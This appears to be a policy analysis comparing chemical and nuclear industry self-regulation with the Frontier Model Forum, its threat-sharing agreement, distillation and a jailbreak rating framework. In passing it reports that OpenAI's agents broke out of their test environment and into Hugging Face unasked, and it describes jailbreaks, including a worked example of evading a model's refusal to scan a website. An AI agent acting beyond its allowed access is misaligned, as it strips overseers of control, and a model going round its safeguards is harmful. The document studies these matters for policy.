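A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived near a plant. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later the American Chemistry Council, created the American version of the Responsible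 Care programme. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities but not results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. The association had not expelled anyone for poor performance by the time of their study, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

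To test whether this was enough, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that factories release. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990. The study weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit:

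expected emissions = a + b₁s + b₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its number of employees, and the other terms are estimated separately for each branch and year. A plant's score depends on how far its actual emissions are above or below the expected figure. The company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

Larger companies, better-known companies and those that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members. Members were also dirtier than comparable firms. This could be adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts poor performers because membership makes them look respectable. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection as one of the main challenges to self-regulation, along with free riding and shirking by members. However, dirty firms may join because they have the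 most to learn.

In the study's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. But that method reveals little about companies that were members from the start, because it relies on those that joined or left later. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, not that it made them worse. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half during the period, but most of the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier relative to non-members.

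Because companies choose whether to join the programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They found no reduction in pollution at members' plants compared with similar plants outside the programme. In an earlier draft, several versions of the calculation showed that members' plants increased the toxicity-weighted intensity of their air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others, at a time when the average plant was cutting it by 6 per cent a year.

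The programme had a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, the code worked best where members already had strong reasons to follow it. Sceptics make the same argument about AI developers.

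The industry replied that the studies described an outdated programme. In 2002 a spokesman, Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The two pollution studies cover only the years up to 2001, so they cannot show how well the certified programme works.

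King and Lenox had expected outside verification to help distinguish clean companies from dirty ones and to make sanctions possible. But a certificate shows only that a company meets the standard. If the standard requires a waste-reduction plan, an auditor can confirm that the plan exists even if the company's emissions are rising.

### Which conditions apply to AI developers

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | US frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
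|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The company itself | The company, and outside testers by agreement |
| Consequence of a bad result | Pressure on the board, possible loss of insurance | Offers of help, and in theory expulsion | No common penalty |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental agencies, which did not enforce the code | Federal testers with no power to stop a release |
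| Members | 27 in 2007 | About 180 | Five |
| Competition for customers | Little at first, more since deregulation | Yes | Yes |

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. It has influence mainly because a board, an insurer and sometimes a regulator can act on what it finds. AI developers do not appear to have a shared insurer like NEIL, and a company as large as Google could pay for many losses itself. Six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors, who could supply reports, but for now nobody reading those reports would have similar power over the developer.

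Candour and enforcement are also in tension. Peach Bottom's managers could disregard INPO's criticism while it stayed confidential, but when Pate's letter went to the NRC, it ended up in the agency's public files despite being marked private. AI developers would have good reason to fear similar disclosure.

King and Lenox, following Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from well-informed outsiders. They write that INPO has twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. At Peach Bottom, however, the order came before Pate asked for the NRC to see his letter. The NRC closed that plant because of how the plant's staff behaved, without waiting for an accident. California's proposed shutdown power would apply much later, only after a company had refused to act.

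A shared reputation helped start both schemes but did not guarantee that members would comply. According to Marvin Fertel, who led the Nuclear Energy Institute, INPO made sure that no member did anything to "hurt the industry as a whole". Chemical companies had a similar fear, but their association could also protect them by improving the industry's image. The campaign group PIRG (1998) phoned 187 members' plants to test the industry's promise of openness, and could not reach anyone to answer its questions at 39 per cent of them. AI developers have a weaker shared reputation, because customers know ChatGPT and Claude by name and can switch after an accident.

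Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to copying INPO. American utilities mostly did not compete for customers when they founded it, so they risked little by showing a visiting engineer how they trained operators. Some now compete, and INPO reports that they still share safety information but withhold data on power markets. This suggests that competitors can maintain an established scheme, but not that they would have started one. Electricity is also much the same whoever generates it, so a visiting engineer has few product secrets to learn.

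The risk to an AI developer's trade secrets would depend on what the visitors inspected. Checking how securely it isolates its test environments, or how quickly its managers respond to warnings, would reveal much less than testing an unreleased model, and would cover the kind of failure that let agents into Hugging Face. INPO evaluates utilities' headquarters as well as their plants, and Pate concluded that Peach Bottom's main problem was at headquarters. Inspecting the organisation also makes sense because a developer may replace its leading model several times between visits two years apart.

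Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether such visits worked. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined the program. AI developers have no equivalent public record that covers both members and non-members. California's proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents could help create one if the state published the reports in a form that allowed comparison between developers.

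## The Frontier Model Forum and its choice of subjects

The nuclear and chemical industries each had a body that at least claimed to check on its members. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent for AI developers, but it does much less checking. It looks at a company's safety practices when the company applies to join. After that, it mostly writes guidance, helps members warn one another about threats, and funds research, all on a fairly narrow range of subjects.

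### Founding and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they said it would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection. The aims listed in the Forum's *Our mission* no longer include such uses. In October 2023 the four companies appointed Chris Meserole executive director. He had run the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

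Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the forum still had the same six members in June 2026. xAI is the only one of the five American frontier developers outside the forum, although it agreed to government testing in May 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are also outside, as are many companies that publish open-weight models. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a separate coalition with eight of these smaller firms, including Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, to build an open model.

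The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and promise at least three years of financial support. The most demanding criterion is evidence of a safety review that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". But each company designs its own review and decides what would trigger a delay, so a member could meet this criterion without ever delaying a deployment.

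The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so companies somewhat behind the leaders can qualify. The founders' definition covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excluded every existing model.

### Governance and money

Meserole answers to an operating board with one representative from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists the six representatives and their job titles, none of which is head of research. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have titles in policy or in global or public affairs. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director from its cloud business.

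The founders also promised an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's governance page still included this promise, but the 2026 version lists only the executive director and the operating board. Outsiders take part in workshops and expert groups but seem to have no formal say in what the Forum works on.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and it spent between 55 and 61 per cent of its budget on programmes. INPO has about 37 times as much money each year. A body this small could not send 20-person teams to inspect its members, even if they wanted it to.

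The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, an American tax category for business leagues that also covers the US Chamber of Commerce. The law allows such bodies to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. The policy helps it avoid the kind of dispute over lobbying that led Apple and PG&E to leave the Chamber in 2009. Each member can still lobby for the laws it prefers.

### What the Forum has published

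By 10 September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had listed 30 documents: 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, a research update, five comments to government agencies and one testimony to Congress. The breakdown below assigns each document to one subject based on its title.

| Subject | Documents | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 6 | The parts of a company's safety policy, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment |
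| Evaluation methods | 6 | Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), test design, tests in several languages |
| Biology | 6 | Types of test, reporting of results, a threshold, safeguards, agents that use biological tools |
| Security of models and agents | 4 | Basic security practices, security of agents, distillation |
| Cyber | 3 | AI for defenders, cyber risks in safety frameworks, the testimony |
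| Nuclear | 1 | Frontier AI and nuclear security |
| Monitoring of model reasoning | 1 | Whether people can oversee a model by reading the steps it writes out before answering |
| Other | 3 | Measuring training compute, sharing information about incidents, the federal AI Action Plan |

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A few documents could go in a neighbouring row. For example, the report on third-party assessments covers both testing and frameworks. Moving it would not change the overall finding that 12 of the 30 documents are about how a company should test its models and manage the risks.

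The Forum's emphasis has shifted towards cyber risks and security. Two of the 20 documents from 2023 to 2025 were on either subject, compared with five of the ten from 2026. The Forum has since added a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November. The site menu in the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* now includes a nuclear workstream alongside the four in the annual report: biology, cyber, security and safety frameworks.

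Judging by their titles, most of the Forum's publications on particular hazards are about people misusing models. Fewer are about models that misbehave on their own, although the brief on monitoring reasoning is relevant to that problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, but as of 10 September nothing on the Forum's list was about that intrusion.

### What the Forum has left alone

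None of the 30 titles concerns the pace of development. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic called in early June 2026 for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Amodei's appeal followed in September. Anthropic issued both under its own name, not the Forum's.

The Forum has not taken a position on binding rules either. All five of its public comments answered requests or drafts from US federal agencies, mostly on technical guidance and standards, and none was about a bill. No title mentions liability. The closest is the May 2026 brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, which covers what companies tell each other and the authorities.

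The Forum's work on thresholds, which appear in the titles of three papers from 2025, is the closest it has come to a contested subject. The annual report says the biosafety paper reflects an emerging industry consensus on a "core biosafety threshold". A model that reaches this threshold may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. The threshold does not require a company to hold the model back, and each developer judges for itself whether its model has reached it.

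The companies' own safety frameworks are often vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but readers can check for these gaps in the published frameworks. A common numerical threshold that obliged members to delay a release would fill one of them.

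The Forum has no paper on whether or when developers should release open weights. Checking only titles can miss a passage in a paper on another subject, but if the Forum wanted to give guidance on open weights, it would presumably mention them in a title.

### Meserole's testimony to Congress

On 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. He said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and try to inform the debate instead (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

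He mainly argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models were in line with earlier trends, and that lawmakers should therefore not have been surprised. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within roughly a year. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93 per cent for its Mythos model a few months later. He also described cases, beginning in 2024, in which AI systems found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

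The benchmark forecast is fairly weak support for this, because SWE-bench measures how well a model fixes bugs, not how well it breaks into systems. The record of discovered flaws is more relevant. Even if Meserole is right, a predictable advance may still be too fast for defenders. He told lawmakers that the trend was set to continue and they would have to stay alert, but he did not discuss whether developers should slow down.

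He was more forceful about distillation. He warned that foreign competitors could use it to copy American models without their safeguards, and that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. He brought up open release only when describing what criminals could do with a published distilled model. He did not mention the open-weight models that Forum members publish.

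In his testimony, Meserole asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than build new ones. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. These requests are modest. All of them would make cooperation safer for members, and none would oblige a member to act. That week Obernolte and Trahan released a draft federal law that would require developers to hire outside auditors. Meserole did not discuss the draft, though it may have come out too late for him to include it.

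### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Forum's members announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million to pay outside researchers. The annual report now puts the total at $12 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Amazon and Meta are not among the listed funders. The Forum's accounts of the fund do not show how much of the money came from the companies.

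The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, announced in April 2024, it invited researchers rather than holding an open competition, and gave 12 recipients $4 million. It would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. OpenAI and Anthropic later set the same limit in their draft contract for testing each other's models.

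The second round drew more than 100 proposals, 11 of which won a total of more than $5.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects. Apollo Research, a non-profit, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme, meaning they pursue hidden aims. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might lead to large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

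One product of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built from 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original micrographs and photographs. It measures how much a model would help someone working in a laboratory. Researchers and regulators can use it as well as developers, so it is one of the Forum's more useful contributions to outside testing.

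The fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it at first, with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The call for the second round had closed that January under Meridian, but the Forum made the awards in November. The Forum, whose board consists of employees of six companies, now decides who gets money to study those companies' models.

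There is no sign that the Forum has used this position to protect its members, and some of the grants could well produce findings that embarrass them. But the Forum can steer research by choosing what to fund, without suppressing any results. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects. None of the 11 titles in the second round concerns pace, liability or the release of open weights.

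### Why these subjects and not others

Disagreement among the members is a good explanation for the Forum's silence on open weights. When Meta joined, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, spoke of "a safer and open AI ecosystem". Guidance against publishing weights above some capability level would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep theirs private.

Members' interests coincide on distillation. Google published a report on it on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI raised it in a letter to a House committee the same day. Anthropic followed on 23 February, and so did the Forum with its issue brief. Cheap copies of their models threaten members' sales as well as public safety, so the companies had a commercial reason to speak.

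But disagreement among members does not fully explain the Forum's choice of subjects. All six members would probably like to limit their liability, yet the Forum has not called for it. Its agenda was also narrow before Meta joined. The four founders, all of which sold access to closed models, left pace, liability and open release out of their 2023 announcement. Amodei and Zuckerberg did not publicly disagree over pace until September 2026.

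Caution about antitrust law could explain why the Forum has not addressed the pace of development or thresholds that would stop a release, since competitors who agree to delay their products can face legal trouble. Meserole's request for guidance suggests that the worry is real. But the members still signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, which suggests they can work around it when they want something enough. Antitrust does not explain the silence on bills and liability, because the law generally protects companies that petition the government together. Nor would it prevent the Forum from publishing a technical paper on how well safeguards hold up once anyone can download a model.

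The Forum's remit explains most of the remaining gaps in the subjects it takes up. It concentrates on large risks to public safety, such as biological and cyber attacks, and does not lobby, which is why it avoids liability and binding rules. The remit is not enough to explain the gaps on open weights and numerical thresholds. Whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights and where to set thresholds are both technical questions about public safety, and the Forum has already done much of the groundwork on thresholds.

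The members wrote the remit themselves and fund the work done under it, so it may reflect what they expected to disagree about. A record of proposals that the board considered and dropped would help to separate the effects of the remit, disagreement and antitrust caution. On the evidence available, the remit is the main reason for the pattern. Disagreement and antitrust caution probably matter most for the technical subjects that the remit does not exclude.

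Some gaps may exist simply because the Forum has $3 million a year and has to leave some things out. The founders promised to coordinate research on interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. No Forum title is about it, although no member is likely to object and it raises no obvious antitrust problem.

### Public relations and the Forum's own account

When the Forum was founded, Futurism called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines, sanctions or prosecutions. On this view, the Forum mainly serves to reassure the public and lawmakers that the industry is taking care of safety. Futurism was making a prediction about a body that had not yet done anything, but it was right about enforcement.

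Several facts fit this charge. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's board works in policy or public affairs. The Forum's announcements often include praise from members' executives. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, for example, has endorsements from every member except Meta. In his testimony, Meserole spoke approvingly of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders and criticised no member.

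When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum said its members want to get safety right "because it's the right thing to do" and because safer AI is more useful. The second reason includes self-interest, since a more useful product is easier to sell. Meserole told Congress that he took the job because he believed the public and policymakers would need credible channels for information about what frontier models can do.

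The Forum can fairly be described as doing real technical work on risks that its members have a common reason to reduce, while the members also benefit from being seen to do it. Publicity alone would not easily explain why it has a private channel on threats, whose contents the public never sees, or why it funds a virology test that could make members' models look bad.

It is much harder to tell whether the guidance changes what members do. Neither the annual report nor the list of publications shows which companies follow the Forum's recommended practices. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell if a company helped write a paper on good testing, endorsed it in public and tested its own models less thoroughly than the paper recommends.

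## Sharing threat information and rating jailbreaks

The Forum's members cooperate most closely on attacks against their models. One such attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An attacker who finds a jailbreak for ChatGPT can try it on Claude and Gemini the same day, so a company that is warned early may be able to block it. Since 2025 the members have had an agreement to exchange such warnings. They have also started to share evidence about companies that copy their models, and in autumn 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

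### The agreement of March 2025

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. Experts and lawyers from the companies had spent about a year working out what rivals could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information, and each reveals something different about the company that shares it.

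| Kind of information | Examples | What a company reveals by sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | Where its own safeguards fail |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use | That someone has attacked it, perhaps successfully |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks, or to act on its own | What its models can do, and what worries its testers |

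The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, so a member could not use it to share information about, say, biased answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine uses of shared information that the agreement permits, all related to safety or security. A company that learns how a rival's model fails may use the information to test and strengthen its own model, but not to win over the rival's customers.

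Sharing is voluntary, and only the six members take part. xAI, the Chinese developers, governments and independent researchers receive nothing through this channel. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on that expansion.

Before the agreement, the Forum arranged briefings on material that was already public, namely jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports about misuse. Members have since exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to build datasets for testing how models respond to "dual-use" requests, which could come from either a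 defender or an attacker. It considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

This counts as shared safety testing because rivals use one another's findings to test their own models, but it is a limited form. No member has to give another company access to its model, and each decides which findings to share. A company can also fix a weakness before telling its rivals about it, which makes the admission much less embarrassing.

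The Forum gave no figures for how much the members had shared. In May it said that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any. It could publish the number of reports each year, how long members took to pass on a new jailbreak and how many fixes followed, without naming a company or revealing a technique. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the exchange is busy or handles only a few reports a year.

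The agreement might also have helped with the 2026 intrusions, since its list of worrying capabilities includes models acting on their own. OpenAI could have used it to warn rivals that its agents had left their test environment, but whether it did is unknown. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements about the agreement, the latest from 12 May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

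### Banks, independent researchers and regulators

Banks have exchanged warnings of this kind for much longer. American financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 1999, and it now has thousands of members. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can send the other members a technical description so they can search their own systems for it. Banks compete for customers, but they gain little when thieves rob a competitor, because the same thieves may target them next.

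AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate, but their reports are more sensitive. A bank's warning mostly describes the attacker's tools, whereas a jailbreak report also describes a fault in the company's own product. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to fix. A company that tells a rival about one of these is trusting it with a weakness that may remain open for months.

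Many jailbreaks come from people outside the companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, published in August 2026, describes research that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. The researchers combined only simple techniques that were already public. People who find such flaws need a dependable way to report them, and the Forum's agreement doesn't provide one. They can report a flaw to the developer, as with Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic takes reports through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, but the developer then decides whether to tell its rivals.

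The Forum is also trying to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting to governments. It argued in its May brief that companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, or if taking part obliges them to report to a regulator. It proposed that near-misses and minor incidents should mostly go through voluntary channels. Nuclear operators make a similar case for confidentiality, and it is reasonable. But INPO has to make sure that legally reportable problems reach the regulator, and the Forum has described no such duty for itself. Its proposal would also suit its members, because regulators would hear less about near-misses.

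There is mixed evidence on how well members defend their models after more than a year of sharing. In July 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Google helped found the Forum, but xAI has never joined.

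The comparison is rough, since it covers only four models and Google's was several months older than the two that resisted attack. It also can't show how Google's model would have done without the agreement. But it suggests that knowing about an attack isn't enough to stop it. A company also has to pay for defences and accept that they will sometimes block legitimate customers, and the agreement requires neither.

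### Distillation

Developers often distil their own models, training a smaller "student" on the answers of a larger "teacher", for instance to make a cheaper version of a flagship model. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) calls this authorised distillation. Adversarial distillation is copying a model in this way without its owner's permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying their models in this way, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper by IAPS, a think tank that wants the US government to step in. The companies' evidence comes from their own records of who used their models and how. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and legitimate business customers may also send a very large number of requests, so any estimate of the scale of the copying depends partly on the company's judgement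 about which accounts were suspicious.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese copying through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, says the companies will work together to detect the copying and report on it publicly. By contrast, members share jailbreaks confidentially. Publishing a jailbreak would expose a weakness and could help attackers, whereas publicity about copying may help the companies win government support.

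The companies oppose copying for both safety and commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious actors could reproduce a model's core abilities without its safeguards. The commercial argument is that a copy can undercut the original, because whoever made it didn't pay for most of the research.

If a foreign company copied Claude, added careful safeguards and sold the result at half the price, Anthropic would lose as many customers as it would to a copy without safeguards, but the copy would pose little danger to the public. If a criminal gang copied enough of Claude to help with its own attacks and never sold anything, Anthropic would lose almost no income, but the danger would be real. Companies that cared only about safety would therefore focus on the gang rather than the competitor, and companies that cared only about sales would do the reverse.

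The plan FDD describes doesn't show which motive matters more to the companies, because either one would give them reason to stop a large Chinese developer from selling a cheap copy with weak safeguards. FDD's language of theft and espionage reflects the think tank's own view, so it doesn't show the companies' motives either.

The safety argument has limits. If the teacher refuses dangerous requests, its answers give the student little dangerous material to learn from. The risk comes more from general skills such as programming, which the student can learn without learning when to refuse. That risk is greatest when the copy comes close to the original, as the Forum says is possible. But the same reasoning applies to open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. If the Forum were concerned only with missing safeguards, it would have as much reason to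 write about open weights as about distillation.

The members also need the safety argument to use the existing agreement. Evidence about a network of fake accounts could count as threat information, but the agreement lets recipients use it only for safety and security. Without a safety justification, rivals who told one another which customers to refuse could also appear to be organising a boycott, which is risky under antitrust law.

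A company gives up little by taking part. It tells its rivals which accounts it has blocked, and perhaps how it spotted them. In return, it learns whom they have blocked and can block the same people before they start copying its own models. Each company would look for copying anyway to protect its sales, so the joint effort mainly makes that work cheaper. The effort is not shared safety testing, because the companies are examining customers' behaviour, not testing models for dangerous abilities.

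IAPS considers the companies' own defences necessary but insufficient. It cites Anthropic's observation that large-scale copying still takes substantial computing power, so American export controls on chips can restrict it.

### Why developers wanted a common scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to disable a version of its Mythos model (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*). AI Frontiers reports that the government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked for a narrow range of cyber tasks.

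When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe this, and it hoped the scale would let them discuss the risks consistently.

This gives developers a strong commercial reason to want a common scale. If officials can take a new model off the market over a single jailbreak, its developer needs an accepted way to show that the jailbreak is minor. The same scale would also make it harder for the developer to play down a serious jailbreak, though whether the public benefits depends on who does the scoring.

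For two decades, the cybersecurity industry has used a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate software flaws so that companies know which to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that nobody will ever eliminate jailbreaks completely, so organisations need a similar scale to decide which ones deserve attention.

### How the Jailbreak Rating Framework works

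The Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in autumn 2026. It is taking comments until 21 December and has advised against relying on the ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Each one receives a score from 0 to 3 on four components.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
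|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The model helps about as much as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
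| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to produce a final rating from low to critical.

Suppose a researcher owns a practice website and finds a way of wording requests that gets a model to check the site for well-known weaknesses, which it normally refuses to do. The model works slightly faster than free scanning software, so the capability gain is 1. The technique works on similar websites but for no other task, so its scope is also 1. A beginner could use it, so deployment is 3, and it is already widely available online, so discovery is 3. If the scores are added, the total is 8 out of 12.

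Another jailbreak might remove nearly all of the model's protection against one kind of attack, but only a skilled person with a large budget could find and use it. It might score 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 5. Simply adding the scores therefore ranks the harmless trick above the jailbreak that gives attackers a new capability.

The Forum avoids this by using capability gain to set a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. The researcher's trick can't rate very highly however easy it is to use, and the rarer jailbreak can't rate very low however hard it is to find. A company should still deal with a jailbreak that has a capability gain of 0, using its ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

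Anthropic's draft from July is very similar. It also has four components and stops scoring if the capability gain is zero. One difference is that Anthropic treats the calculated score as a minimum. The company can raise the final level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it. Tom's Hardware noticed the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version.

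Both scales measure capability gain relative to what attackers can already get, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

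This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, and it also protects cautious developers. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many harmless requests to be on the safe side. Getting around one of those blocks is technically a jailbreak, but it scores zero because the person gains nothing from it.

However, it also means that one company's carelessness can improve another company's ratings. If a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can get dangerous help from it, so a jailbreak of an equally capable but better protected rival adds less than before. The jailbreak's rating falls, although the rival's model is no safer and the public is in more danger. A distilled copy without safeguards would have the same effect. The scale therefore can't show whether the industry's defences as a whole are improving. That would require a measure that doesn't depend on what other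 models allow, such as FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to break each model.

### What a rating commits a company to

Kumari reported in *Explained* in November that the Forum wants to help developers see which jailbreaks need attention. But a company that rates a jailbreak as critical doesn't have to fix it, publish it or delay a launch. The rating can stay with the engineers who worked it out, whereas INPO's grades go to a nuclear plant's chief executive and insurer.

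A member that adopted the scale would give up some freedom to describe its own faults as it likes, which matters only if others see the scores. If Google and OpenAI each rate the jailbreaks of their own models and keep the results private, they share only a method of describing test results, which is a weak form of shared safety testing. If they exchanged scores under the 2025 agreement, each could check whether the other was rating itself too leniently. An outside tester that scored every company's model and published the results would put much more pressure on them, because customers and officials could compare the models directly.

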